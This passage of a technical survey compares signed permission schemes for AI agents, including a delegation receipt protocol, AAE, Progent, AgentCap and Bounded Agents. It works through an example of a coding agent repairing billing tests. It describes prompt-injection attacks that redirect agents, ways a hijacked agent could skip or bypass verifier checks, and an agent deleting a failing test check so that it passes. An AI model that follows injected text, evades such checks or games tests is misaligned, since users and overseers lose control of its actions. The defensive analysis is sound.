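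The log chains its entries with hashes, as gittuf's does, and has the same weakness. Whoever runs the log can withhold the latest entries, including a revocation by Ana, or show different versions to different people, without breaking the chain. Nelson described the chain's protection without this warning in version 9, from May. Version 10 adds the warning and recommends sending summaries of the log to a second, independently monitored log, so that outsiders can compare them.

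The agent also keeps a signed log of its actions, including the ones the verifier refuses. Nelson expects refusals to be an early sign of trouble, because a hijacked agent tends to try unusual actions. However, if an agent bypasses the verifier, its actions don't appear in this log.

### The seven core checks

Before each action, the verifier runs these checks in order, and one failure stops the action:

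1. It refuses the action if the log shows that the receipt has lost its validity through revocation.
2. It tests the signature with the public key in the receipt.
3. It checks the time window.
4. It looks for the action in the allowed list, and refuses if it isn't there or if the denied list also contains it.
5. It compares the action with each prohibition in `boundaries`.
6. If the action runs a program, it hashes a graph of what the program can do and compares the result with the hash in the receipt.
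7. It hashes the operator's current instructions and compares the result with the hash Ana signed.

To revoke the receipt, Ana signs a statement with the same key and publishes it in the log. Nelson recommends that verifiers check for new revocations every 60 seconds when agents act in real time. But by default, a verifier may rely on a stored copy of the revocation list that is up to an hour old, so if Ana revokes at 10:30, the agent might continue until almost 11:30. A verifier working offline normally skips this check, but it must refuse Ana's receipt because she set `revocationRequired` to true. The operator or a designated platform authority may also revoke the receipt, and Ana has to rely on one of them if she has lost her key.

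The algorithm for the fourth check compares only the name of the operation. Taken literally, it would let the agent write to `src/billing/invoice.py`, because "write" appears in Ana's list. Elsewhere, Nelson refers to pairs of operations and resources, so this is probably a mistake, but code that copied the algorithm would not enforce Ana's file limits.

If the agent needs a file outside the list, such as `src/common/money.py`, it may pause and ask Ana for a micro-receipt for that one action. She signs it and the log records it before the agent opens the file. Nelson warns that a dishonest operator could send many requests until the user stopped reading them, and recommends a minimum interval between requests.

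Ana's permission to run the tests depends on the sixth check. Nelson, who presented the project on Hacker News as Commomguy, calls this check the "least mature" part of the protocol and explains that it relies on Safescript, a language whose programs can be analyzed fully before they run. At nine o'clock, nobody can draw up a complete graph of what `pytest` will do, because the agent hasn't written the tests yet. If the graph covered only `pytest` itself, the hash would still match after the agent added a network request to a test.

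### Issue time or action time

For the third check, the draft's outline compares the time window with the log timestamp, which Nelson defines as the moment of issue. The detailed algorithm uses the current time instead. The two rules give different results for Ana:

| Log records the receipt | Agent acts | Outline: log time | Algorithm: current time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:45 | 10:00 | Refuses | Allows |
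| 09:02 | 10:00 | Allows | Allows |
| 09:02 | 15:00 | Allows | Refuses |

Only the algorithm gives Ana the time window she wants. Under the outline, a receipt she signed a little early would never work, and one she signed at 09:02 would never expire.

The draft forbids using client clocks to determine the current time, since an agent could set its own clock back to get more time. The simplest solution is to run the verifier on another machine. The verifier could instead get a fresh trusted timestamp before each action, which would add a network request every time.

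Clocks can also disagree when nobody has tampered with them. Nelson recommends tolerating a difference of up to five minutes between the verifier's clock and the authority's, so Ana's agent might still be working at 12:04. The algorithm, however, includes no tolerance and rejects requests as soon as noon has passed. If noon is a hard limit for Ana, perhaps because a release starts then, she should set `notAfter` to 11:55.

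### A default that cancels permitted writes

The list of prohibitions may not be empty. For users who have none in mind, Nelson recommends this default:

```json
["deny:write:*", "deny:delete:*", "deny:execute:*"]
```

Nelson describes the default as a ban on writing, deleting and running anything not on the allowed list. But the grammar at the end of the draft defines `deny:write:*` as a ban on all writes to all resources, and the fifth check refuses any action that matches a prohibition, even if the allowed list includes it. With this default, Ana's agent could read the billing tests but not change or run them.

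The draft's own example has the same fault. It allows an agent to write to a calendar and then prohibits all writes, so a verifier that followed the algorithm would refuse every calendar entry. Ana avoids the problem by leaving out the default and prohibiting only deletion and delegation. She doesn't need to prohibit other writes, because the fourth check already refuses any she didn't list.

### Whose key, and who runs the checks

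The second check proves only that the receipt matches the key inside it, so an attacker could sign a receipt for Ana's repository with a different key and put that key in the receipt. The draft calls the signer "the User", but a receipt has no field for the user's name, and none of the 15 checks compares the key with a record of who owns the files.

The rest of the draft doesn't close this gap. Following its advice to use secure hardware and replace keys every 90 days makes a key harder to steal or misuse, but doesn't link the key to a person. Nelson rightly makes only the narrow formal claim that a valid receipt shows the holder of the private key authorized its content. A verifier therefore needs its own trusted list of owners and their keys. SPKI starts from such a list, gittuf has its root keys, and AP2 can rely on a bank's credential.

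The draft also has the agent run the checks. A language model that followed a prompt injection could skip them. Even if the operator puts the checks in an ordinary program around the model, that program belongs to the operator, whom DRP is supposed to hold to account.

Nelson acknowledges that a compromised agent program could obtain a "permit" result and then ignore the limits, and proposes two further layers to address this. First, the agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which software it has loaded. Second, a small program inside the Linux kernel checks every attempt to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. This second layer would also apply to the code inside Ana's tests, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover.

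According to Nelson, enforcement is complete only with all three layers. The prototype only simulates the protected hardware in software, and the kernel program isn't on the draft's list of implemented and planned features. Until both exist, Ana would do better to have her code host verify the receipt before it releases or accepts a file, and to run the tests in a sandbox.

### What the instruction hash detects

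DRP's seventh check ties a permission to a hash of the operator's instructions, which none of the formats in the earlier sections does. Suppose the operator shows Ana the instruction "Repair the failing billing tests. Keep every check." At 10:00 it adds "Remove checks that can't be fixed quickly." The new text has a different hash, so the verifier refuses the agent's next action and reports the change to Ana.

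The hash check works only if the verifier receives the same text as the model. A dishonest operator could give the old instructions to the verifier and the new ones to the agent, and the hashes would match. Nelson writes that any deviation is provable from the log "without additional trust assumptions", but the log contains only the hash of what Ana signed. Establishing what the agent received still requires either trust in the operator's software or protected hardware.

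The check also detects changes in wording, not in meaning. If the operator corrects a spelling mistake, Ana has to sign a new receipt. If the instructions include the current date or notes from an earlier session, the hash may change every day. But the instruction "Follow the team's testing guide" keeps the same hash even if someone rewrites the guide.

For Ana's task row, this still improves on a free-text description, because her signature covers the exact words the agent is supposed to receive. But the operator supplies those words, and the verifier can't tell whether the agent follows them, so an agent that deletes a failing check still passes verification. Nelson recognizes this gap between what a user permits and what the user intends, giving the example of someone who allows an agent to write to a calendar but doesn't want it to delete every event.

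### The optional checks

The remaining eight checks mostly depend on extra fields or on information that the agent's software supplies. Two of them detect other changes since Ana signed, one in the model's name, version and settings and the other in the descriptions of the agent's tools. When a provider updates a model behind the same name, the agent stops until the user approves the new version or, under a stricter setting, signs a new receipt. The model check uses the name and version rather than the weights, so it can miss a substitution that the operator doesn't declare.

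Two more checks concern the text the agent reads. The verifier can compare a tool's output with a hash in the receipt, which helps only if Ana knows the output in advance. It can also refuse an action whose instruction came from an untrusted source, such as a web page. Nelson calls this the main defense against prompt injection. But the agent's software has to label each action with the source of its instruction, and a model that has read both Ana's request and a malicious comment can't reliably report which one caused its next step. If the label is missing, the verifier skips the check.

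A session check gives each action a risk score and requires the user's approval for any action that scores 40 or more. Performing the same kind of action more than ten times in a minute adds 25 points, and exceeding 50 actions in a session adds 15. Late in the morning, reading a dozen test files within a minute could therefore trigger an approval request to Ana, even though this is normal repair work.

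The draft also has a separate trust score, which starts at 100 and by default falls by only 0.8 points for each detected prompt injection. The session is suspended only when the score drops below 10, which would take about 113 detections if nothing else changed the score. Each detection also carries 40 risk points, which can still trigger a request for approval.

The replay check has a more serious problem. In the algorithm, the verifier refuses any receipt already presented in the same session. Since the agent presents the receipt for every action, it could read one file but take no further action. Elsewhere, Nelson says the check blocks only simultaneous use, which would let a repair proceed one step at a time.

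The last two checks cover delegation and changes in the owner's rights. A lead agent can write a narrower sub-receipt for a helper, and the verifier compares it with the parent receipt. The lead agent may add its own signature to connect the two, but the verifier tests that signature with Ana's key from the parent receipt, so it would fail unless the agent held her private key. If the signature is missing, the verifier skips this test, and it checks the sub-receipt's main signature with whatever key the sub-receipt contains. Anyone who can find the identifier of Ana's receipt in the log could therefore write a narrower sub-receipt that passes. Her `deny:delegate:*` wouldn't prevent this, because the verifier ignores the parent's prohibitions when it checks a sub-receipt.

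If Ana's own rights change, for example if she leaves the billing team at 10:00, the protocol by default allows the agent's action and recommends a new authorization. For the change to stop the agent at once, she must have chosen the "block" setting when she signed.

### Letting a trial run propose the permissions

Ana has to know which files a repair needs before she can list them. DRP's scope discovery replaces her guess with a trial run:

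1. The agent attempts the task in a sandbox. Substitute tools record each operation and return invented data, so nothing real changes.
2. Software turns the record into a draft list of permissions. It denies deletion, running programs and payments by default, and flags risky operations.
3. The user or the operator reads a plain-language summary and adds or removes permissions.
4. The user signs a receipt with the approved list.

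In the draft's example, 47 recorded operations reduce to two permissions: reading email and writing to a calendar. This suits a routine job, where the agent will probably use the same few tools each time.

A repair depends much more on what the files contain. If the agent reads an invented version of `invoice.py`, it won't find the real fault or discover that the calculation depends on `src/common/money.py`. Ana would get a better list if the trial used a disposable copy of her repository with no secrets in it. But the agent would then read the real code, and any malicious comment in it could influence which permissions the trial proposed.

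A trial run also shows what the agent did, which may be more than the task required. Zhou and Zhang's report-writing agent, for example, could get permission for the hosted service simply because it used that service in the trial. But a single run can also miss a step that the agent needs only occasionally. The draft reports no measurements of either error, so it can't be compared with the figures for MiniScope or the Cisco matcher.

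Nelson calls the review in step 3 "the moment of genuine human authorization". Yet the protocol lets the operator perform it, and a "guided mode" for operators who trust their agent runs all four stages automatically, so the agent in effect sets its own permissions through its behavior. Ana should treat the draft list as a suggestion, compare it with the task and sign it herself.

### The Agent Authorization Envelope

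A newer individual draft handles some of these problems differently. Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, divides a grant into a mandate, which lists the permitted actions, constraints, which limit them, and a validity period. Version 2 dates from September 2026 and expires on 10 March 2027. Kroehl derived the format from a system that has been in production since March. The central part of Ana's envelope could read:

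```json
{
  "mandate": {
    "actions": ["read", "write", "run"],
    "purpose": "Repair the failing billing tests",
    "principal_did": "did:example:ana"
  },
  "constraints": {
    "read_paths":  { "value": ["src/billing/**", "tests/billing/**"], "required": true },
    "write_paths": { "value": ["tests/billing/**"], "required": true },
    "commands":    { "value": ["pytest tests/billing"], "required": true },
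    "network":     { "value": "none", "required": true }
  },
  "validity": {
    "not_before": "2026-12-07T09:00:00Z",
    "not_after": "2026-12-07T12:00:00Z",
    "revocation_check": "https://codehost.example/revocation/{id}",
    "single_use": false
  }
}
```

The four constraints are made up for this example, since Kroehl's recommended types cover transaction values, internet domains and the rate of actions. A service that doesn't recognize a required constraint must reject the envelope, so Ana's code host would have to define all four before it could accept her envelope.

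In AAE, the service that receives the request does the verification, so a hijacked agent can't skip the check if that service is the only way to reach the files. The envelope names the agent. AAE also avoids DRP's problem of self-asserted keys, because the verifier looks up the signing key through the issuer's decentralized identifier (DID), a web-style name that leads to a record of the issuer's keys. Someone still has to establish that the DID belongs to a party entitled to grant access to Ana's repository.

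That party may not be Ana. Kroehl expects the issuer to be the person or organization responsible for the agent or, typically, a trust registry. If a registry signs, the envelope names Ana in `principal_did` but doesn't contain her signature, much like an OAuth token.

| Field | Delegation receipt | Agent Authorization Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A signature, with nothing to link the key to Ana | Named, but a registry may sign |
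| Agent | No required field | Named by its identifier |
| Operations | Read, write, execute, delete and delegate | Whatever the service defines |
| File set | Resource patterns with an undefined wildcard | Possible with a custom constraint |
| Task | The operator's instructions, with a check for changes | A purpose, for audit logs |
| Time window | Start and end, with conflicting rules for the check | Start and end |
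| Onward delegation | Prohibition possible, but the check on sub-receipts ignores it | An optional delegation policy |

AAE also has an optional list of detailed grants, each of which allows an action, holds it for approval or forbids it. A service that can't evaluate these grants must reject the envelope rather than fall back on the broader list of actions.

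## Permissions issued for each tool call: AgentCap and Bounded Agents

A delegation receipt covers a whole job, so Ana's agent holds every permission in the receipt from nine o'clock until noon, even while it is only reading. AgentCap, a research system from November 2026, gives the agent no permissions in advance. For each tool call the agent proposes, a program outside the model decides whether to issue a signed permission that lasts for seconds. Bounded Agents, a design from August 2026, keeps one permission for the whole session but also checks each call against what the agent has already done. Both papers report results from hundreds of test attacks, which provide some evidence of how much narrow permissions help and what drawbacks they have.

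### Rules about values as well as tools

Agent software usually lets a developer choose which tools an agent has, but an agent with a payment tool can then pay anyone. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit the tools by default, but none checks the values in each call. In a demonstration, LangChain carried out an unauthorized payout, while a check on values refused the same payout.

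Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, proposed a system that checks both. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions on its arguments. An ordinary program applies the prohibitions first and blocks any call that no rule allows. Slightly simplified, Ana's rules would be:

```
allow read_file   when { path match "^(src|tests)/billing/" }
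allow write_file  when { path match "^tests/billing/" }
allow run_command when { command == "pytest tests/billing" }
```

As with SPKI's prefixes, the verifier has to resolve each path before comparing it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) adapts Progent to coding agents using similar hand-written rules, such as one that lets an agent modify only a single target file.

Few people would write rules for every job, so a language model drafts them from the user's request. It can also propose changes while the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent doesn't find out that it has to post a message on Slack until it opens the email. But the model that proposes changes also reads what the agent has read, including any text from an attacker.

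Progent therefore checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas. If P is the current policy, P′ the proposed one and A(P) the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs the user's approval, given either case by case or in advance. If the model proposes to confine Ana's agent to `test_invoice.py`, the limit applies immediately. If a malicious comment leads the model to propose adding the deployment folder, Progent detects that this would widen the policy and can ask Ana for approval.

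Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it, although the test automatically approved every widening of the policy. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were widenings, so a reviewer would need to check few changes.

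### How AgentCap decides on a payment

Progent checks a call and then either lets it through or blocks it. AgentCap adds a signed token between the decision and the action, so that a separate gateway can confirm the decision. The example in *AGENTCAP* is a bank payment, for which the policy has these settings:

| Setting | Value for a payment |
|---|---|
| `action` and `resource` | Writing to the account's list of transfers |
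| `intent` | Paying a bill or sending a payment |
| `trust` | A score of 0.8 or more |
| `requires` | Permission to check the balance, called `get_balance` |
| `ttl` | A token lifetime of 30 seconds |
| `budget` | One call |
| `deny_groups` | Membership of `financial_write`, a group that the policy can keep apart from others |
| `bound_params` | The recipient, whose origin the engine has to check |

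When the agent proposes a payment, it also declares a purpose, such as `pay_bill`. The policy engine then tests seven conditions and stops at the first failure:

1. The system has not suspended the agent for suspicious behavior.
2. The tool appears in the catalog of permitted capabilities.
3. The recipient's account has an acceptable origin.
4. The declared purpose is on the list.
5. The agent's trust score is at least 0.8.
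6. The agent already holds a valid token for checking the balance.
7. The new token would not give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions.

If all seven hold, the engine signs a token with these contents:

| Field | In the payment example |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | A unique value |
| Agent and session | The assistant, in this session only |
| Action and resource | Write to `bank_account/transfers` |
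| Declared purpose | `pay_bill` |
| Trust score | The agent's score at the time of issue |
| Issue time and expiry | 30 seconds apart |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | `get_balance` |
| Exclusion groups | `financial_write` |
| Audit reference | The log entry for this decision |

The gateway checks the signature, the expiry, the remaining budget and whether anyone has revoked the token. It also compares the agent, action and resource with those in the token. It forwards the call to the bank's server only after these checks pass.

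The token has no field for the recipient or the amount, so the gateway can't verify from the token alone that a call still has the arguments the policy engine checked. AgentCap relies on a trusted wrapper around the tools to submit the same call to the policy engine and the gateway.

The declared purpose is weak evidence because the model supplies it, and a hijacked agent can declare `pay_bill` as easily as an uncompromised one. The declaration still limits the token to purposes the policy author expected for this tool.

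The trust score can also block honest work. By default an agent starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies its score by 0.7, so one refusal leaves it at 0.56, below the threshold for payments. Each normal action closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could pay a bill again. Three refusals in a row reduce the starting score to 0.274, and AgentCap suspends the agent.

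### Where the recipient came from

The third condition provides most of the protection against prompt injection. Suppose a transaction record contains the text "send the refund to this account", followed by an attacker's account number. A payment to that account would use a permitted tool for a permitted purpose. The attack can still be detected because the account number appears only in text that a stranger could have written.

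AgentCap tracks which source supplied each value. The policy author marks the user's request and some fields of the application's records as trusted, and free-form text that the agent retrieves as untrusted. A protected argument, such as `recipient`, needs support from a trusted source. If the user's request gives an account number, the agent can pay that account even if the number also appears in an untrusted document.

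The check applies to individual arguments because one call can legitimately mix trusted and untrusted material. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send their boss a summary of a web page. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. A rule for the whole call would either block the task or let the page redirect the email.

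Their own monitor, PACT, makes this distinction for every argument. On AgentDojo, it stopped all attacks on the three strongest models they tested. Those models completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 46.4% to 59.8% without a defense. Part of the loss came from mistakes about where values came from. When software had to infer these origins in 20 real tools, it was right 77.4% of the time. A model may shorten, translate or combine what it reads, so a simple text search won't always find the source.

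Some legitimate tasks fail even with perfect tracking. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. The company's account number appears only in the bill, so the paper's system refuses the payment. AgentCap's policy author would also have to decide whether to trust the bill. Trusting it would let an attacker who alters the bill collect the money, but otherwise the agent can't pay.

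Ma and colleagues reduce the problem by accepting values from a source that the user has named and the platform can authenticate. If a user says "follow Alice's email", the system accepts a value from Alice's verified address but not one from a message that merely claims to be from Alice. Of the 96 ordinary tasks in which the system refused a call and the task failed, 83 still involved a value that appeared only in text an attacker could have written.

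For Ana, checking origins gives better protection over which files the agent writes to than over what it puts in them. A path can come from her request or from the code host's list of files, but the agent composes the new text of a test itself, based on code that other people wrote. If the agent follows a malicious comment and copies customer records into `test_invoice.py`, the path is legitimate, and no rule about origins can distinguish the bad text from a proper repair.

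### Ana's grant in AgentCap

The policy language has no path patterns and no conditions on an argument's value apart from its origin. Ana's code host would have to offer a special tool that can write only to the billing tests. The grant for that tool could read:

```
grant write_test {
  tool: write_billing_test
  action: write
  resource: "tests/billing"
  intent: [repair_billing_tests]
  trust: >= 0.5
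  requires: [read_test]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [path]
}
```

Similar grants would cover reading the two folders and running the tests. The permission to read tests should last longer than 30 seconds, because the agent needs a valid read permission when it asks to write, and the model may need a minute to work out the edit.

The `ttl` starts when the engine issues a token, and the language has no field for a start or end time, so someone has to load Ana's policy at 09:00 and remove it at 12:00. A token issued at 11:59:50 would still work until 12:00:20 unless they also revoked it.

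The policy engine signs the tokens, and whoever runs the system supplies the policy, so the tokens are no better proof of Ana's consent than an OAuth token. She could sign a grant in one of the earlier formats and have the host translate it into a policy, but AgentCap doesn't define that step.

Ana can ban onward delegation by leaving out the rule that allows it. If she did allow it, a lead agent could reduce a helper's call budget, lifetime and right to delegate further, but couldn't change the action or the resource. For example, a lead agent with write access to `tests/billing` couldn't limit its helper to `tests/billing/invoices`, though it could with an SPKI certificate. Ana's host would have to define a separate permission for that folder beforehand.

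### Results of the attack tests

AgentCap's developers used all 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and 949 cases that pair a task with an attack. They also used 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that steal data or cause direct harm. For each model they ran the same cases with and without AgentCap:

| | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 |
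|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, without AgentCap | 45.63% | 33.23% | 23.24% | 11.95% |
| Attacks that succeeded, with AgentCap | 5.09% | 0.00% | 8.63% | 0.00% |
| User's task completed under attack, without AgentCap | 73.61% | 75.68% | 74.10% | 72.96% |
| User's task completed under attack, with AgentCap | 74.88% | 75.04% | 69.92% | 69.92% |

Without any attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o (a net loss of three tasks out of 97) and by 7.2 points with GPT-5.4 (a net loss of seven). The developers ran each condition only once, so chance could explain part of these small differences, but it can't plausibly explain a fall from 45.63% to 5.09% over 949 cases.

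The policy had gaps despite the zeros for GPT-5.4. The developers used the same policy for both models, and GPT-4o still carried out some attacks. In some of these, the attacker only wanted the agent to give a certain answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. In others, the attacker's value went into an argument that the policy didn't protect, or came from a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Attacks might get through these gaps with a different model or a more determined attacker.

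The developers wrote the policies themselves, using the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, and finalized them before the test, so they could not tailor a rule to a failed case. But they knew which tasks users would request, and someone writing policies for a general assistant would not.

The same advantage affects their comparison with Progent. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded at about the same rate against both systems, but Progent completed only 68.04% of the ordinary tasks, compared with AgentCap's 78.35%. Under attack, Progent completed 59.64% and AgentCap 74.88%. A model wrote Progent's policies during the test, and they often allowed only the argument values it had predicted. People had prepared AgentCap's policies beforehand, so the comparison doesn't show which way of checking is better.

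The tokens add little delay. Issuing one took a median of 67 millionths of a second, verifying it took 80, and a chain with three levels of delegation took 151.

AgentCap's developers also ran smaller scenarios that each tested one mechanism. In one, an attacker proposed three malicious calls. AgentCap blocked all three and let the intended work finish. A simpler system that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its budget ran out, because it could not distinguish good calls from bad ones.

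A separate program checks a policy before anyone uses it. In one sample policy, it found that an agent could never delete a customer because one rule required a permission that another excluded. Such a check would also help Ana find contradictions before nine o'clock.

### Harder tasks and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's tasks are fairly predictable, which favors any system that fixes permissions early. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduces more open-ended tasks, where the agent has to follow useful instructions it finds along the way. Nearly all the defenses that scored almost perfectly on earlier benchmarks performed poorly on it.

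Ma and colleagues ran Progent on these tasks with GPT-4o-mini. The agent completed 46.7% of them without a defense and only 6.7% with Progent. With their own system, it completed 36.7%, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. They also tried an attacker program that rewrote its text after each failure, for six rounds. Against Progent, it succeeded in more than 12% of cases on two of the models. Rewriting helps when a model that reads the attacker's text influences the policy, but much less when an ordinary program decides based on where a value came from, since different wording doesn't change the origin.

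AgentCap's check on origins should be just as strong, but its developers left adaptive attackers for future work. Ana's repair is more like the open-ended tasks than a bank transfer, so she should expect the agent to ask for further access, such as to `src/common/money.py`.

### A fresh token for the same approval

The payment policy sets a budget of one call per token, and none of the seven conditions depends on how many tokens were issued earlier. After paying, the agent could ask for a new token and pay again.

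This can happen without an attacker. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the network loses the bank's reply. The agent tries again, and a server that records only which tokens have been used issues a new one. The user has paid $1,000, although each token was used only once.

Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 risky actions and left the outcome uncertain in various ways. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost reply and 46% after a timeout. In a separate test, Progent allowed every repeat because the second payment satisfied the same rules as the first.

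Their remedy is to keep a permanent record for each confirmation by the user:

1. The server records the exact action, the confirmation and the number of permitted uses. A repeated request returns this record instead of creating a new one.
2. Before the payment, the server marks one use as "prepared". If two programs try at the same moment, only one succeeds.
3. The server sends the payment with a fixed identifier. If the agent has to try again, it uses the same identifier, and the bank returns the earlier result instead of paying twice.
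4. Once the bank confirms the payment, the server marks the use as "committed".

The third step needs the bank's cooperation. Without it, the server can limit how often it authorizes a payment but can't guarantee that the money moves only once. Handing part of the permission to a helper also reserves part of the budget. AgentCap only compares each helper's budget with the lead agent's, so under that rule alone, three helpers could each receive the full amount.

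Repeated calls matter less for Ana. Reading a file twice does no harm, and her agent may need to run the tests many times. A limit for the whole morning would still be useful if each test run cost money.

### A permission that remembers earlier actions

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a system can check every call carefully and still miss harm that results from two calls together. It therefore keeps a history of the session outside the model, where the agent can't change it.

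When a session begins, the system signs an envelope with the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data. It also contains budgets, banned combinations and a description of the intended work. In plain notation, the main part of Ana's envelope could read:

```
task:      Repair the failing billing tests
read:      src/billing/*, tests/billing/*
write:     tests/billing/*
execute:   billing-test-run
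banned:    read + send_external
expires:   2026-12-07T12:00:00Z
```

Here `billing-test-run` is a name that the gateway would connect to Ana's one permitted command, because the system doesn't check a command's arguments itself.

If an agent brings in a helper, the system allows the helper only the resources, actions and data classes permitted to both, and applies both lists of bans. A helper can therefore be restricted to `tests/billing/invoices/*`, a narrowing that AgentCap's delegation doesn't allow. The six budgets limit the length of the delegation chain, the total potential damage, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, activity across different domains and computing cost. Whatever the parent has already used counts against the helper's budgets from the start. Muruaga proves that the potential damage can't grow along one chain of delegation, but this result alone doesn't limit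 the total for several helpers working in parallel.

The system scores each action by how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data is. If the score is above a set threshold, someone must also give a separate approval for that exact action. The approval contains a hash of the action's type, its target and all its parameters, and works only once, in one session.

If the agent alters one line of a change after Ana approves it, the hash no longer matches, as with a gittuf approval. AgentCap's tokens, by contrast, do not include the tool call's arguments.

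The two systems cover her grant as follows:

| Field | AgentCap | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | No signature; the policy engine signs | No signature; the system signs |
| Agent | Named in each token | Named in the delegation chain |
| Operations | One tool call at a time | Types of action |
| File set | A named resource, without patterns | Resource patterns, separately for each type of action |
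| Task | A purpose that the model declares | A description and patterns fixed at the start |
| Time window | Seconds from issue | An expiry time for the session |
| Onward delegation | Needs an explicit rule | A limit on the length of the chain |

### Two permitted actions that are harmful together

Ana's grant already contains one such pair. With permission to write `tests/billing/test_invoice.py` and permission to run `pytest tests/billing`, the agent can run any code.

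Bounded Agents could ban combining "write" and "execute" in the same session, but this would also stop the repair, since the agent has to change a test and run it to see whether it passes. Banning the combination of reading the billing code and writing tests would stop the repair too, even though an agent could use those two permissions to copy a secret from the billing folder to the test folder.

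A ban is more useful when the task doesn't need both actions. Suppose Ana allowed network access so the agent could download a newer library. The agent could then read her private code and send it to a stranger. If the system classes network requests as `send_external`, her ban on combining them with reading would prevent this, but the agent would have to download the library in one session and repair the tests in another.

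Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a broader version of this idea. An unsupervised agent should have at most two of these three abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating externally. Ana's agent has all three if outside contributors can leave comments in her code. Under the rule, she should at least review its changes before they take effect.

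When the task needs a dangerous pair of actions, the remaining protection is to limit what those actions can do. For Ana, that means running `pytest` in a sandbox. The agent's own precautions don't replace a sandbox well. In one case from *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, an agent was suspicious of a program, so it ran the program on copies of some files in a folder it called a "sandbox". The program could still write outside that folder and left ten junk files in the real workspace.

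*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a way to make such limits depend on the task. It checks requests to the operating system, such as opening or deleting a file, from the agent and any program the agent starts. It uses a language model to assess whether each access is necessary for the task and whether it is harmful. This could catch a test that opens the deployment keys, but the model can misjudge an access, a risk that a fixed rule closing the folder avoids.

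### What the composition result assumes

Muruaga proves that if every outcome the owner wants to prevent requires both types of action in at least one banned pair, no series of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. This is because when an agent attempts the second action in a banned pair, in either order, the system finds the first in the session's history and refuses.

The conditions are hard to meet because someone has to think of every harmful outcome and assign every tool to the right type of action. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

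The system also has to check actions one after another. If one helper reads a file while another sends a message, and the system checks both at once, neither check will find the other action in the history. Each session also has its own history, so an agent can read a file in one session and send a message in the next, an attack that succeeded when Muruaga tried it.

Bounded Agents also makes an exception for pairs of actions that the declared task explicitly needs. If Ana's envelope allows both reading and sending, the system can lift the ban on combining them, and the proof then covers only the bans that remain. The system can also ban longer sequences, such as reading, writing and then sending internally, and the declared task can't lift these bans.

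### Tests that assume a hijacked model

Muruaga wanted to measure the protection without any help from the model's own resistance. In the AgentDojo test, the attacker's call therefore went straight into the agent's work after its first legitimate call. The InjecAgent and ASB tests checked prepared attack calls without running a model at all:

| Attacks | Succeeded without protection | Succeeded with Bounded Agents |
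|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510) | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB, disruptive (200) | 100% | 0% |
| ASB, stealthy (200) | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, sending out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The rate for direct harm is high because one permitted action with a bad argument can be enough, and Bounded Agents bans combinations of actions but doesn't check arguments. Across InjecAgent as a whole, 29.2% of attacks succeeded against Bounded Agents and 8.63% against AgentCap with GPT-4o, but these figures aren't comparable. GPT-4o resisted most of the attacks even without AgentCap, while Muruaga assumed that the model always obeyed the attacker.

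On AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four could delete files because nobody had banned combining reading and deleting. An attack on Ana's tests would usually be like the first 14, since a harmful edit and a proper repair both write to the same folder.

The protection also reduced task completion more than AgentCap's did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell by an average of 13.9 percentage points over three runs when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. The checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases.

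Muruaga also compared Bounded Agents with an earlier version of Progent, using hand-written policies for both. Neither system let an attack succeed in the domains tested. Progent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, and Bounded Agents completed 58.8% and 86.7%. Progent's large losses in the other comparisons came when a model wrote its policies during the job. For predictable tasks like these, a carefully prepared policy seems to matter more than which of the two systems enforces it.

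## Task authorizations compared with access-control lists and capability systems

Even a careful policy can fail when an agent works for two people at once, because the agent may use one person's permission to do the other's job. Computer scientists knew of this problem long before AI agents existed, and it became part of a dispute over whether a system should keep an access-control list of who may use each file or give programs capabilities to carry with them. Signed grants combine elements of both approaches.

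### The compiler and the billing file

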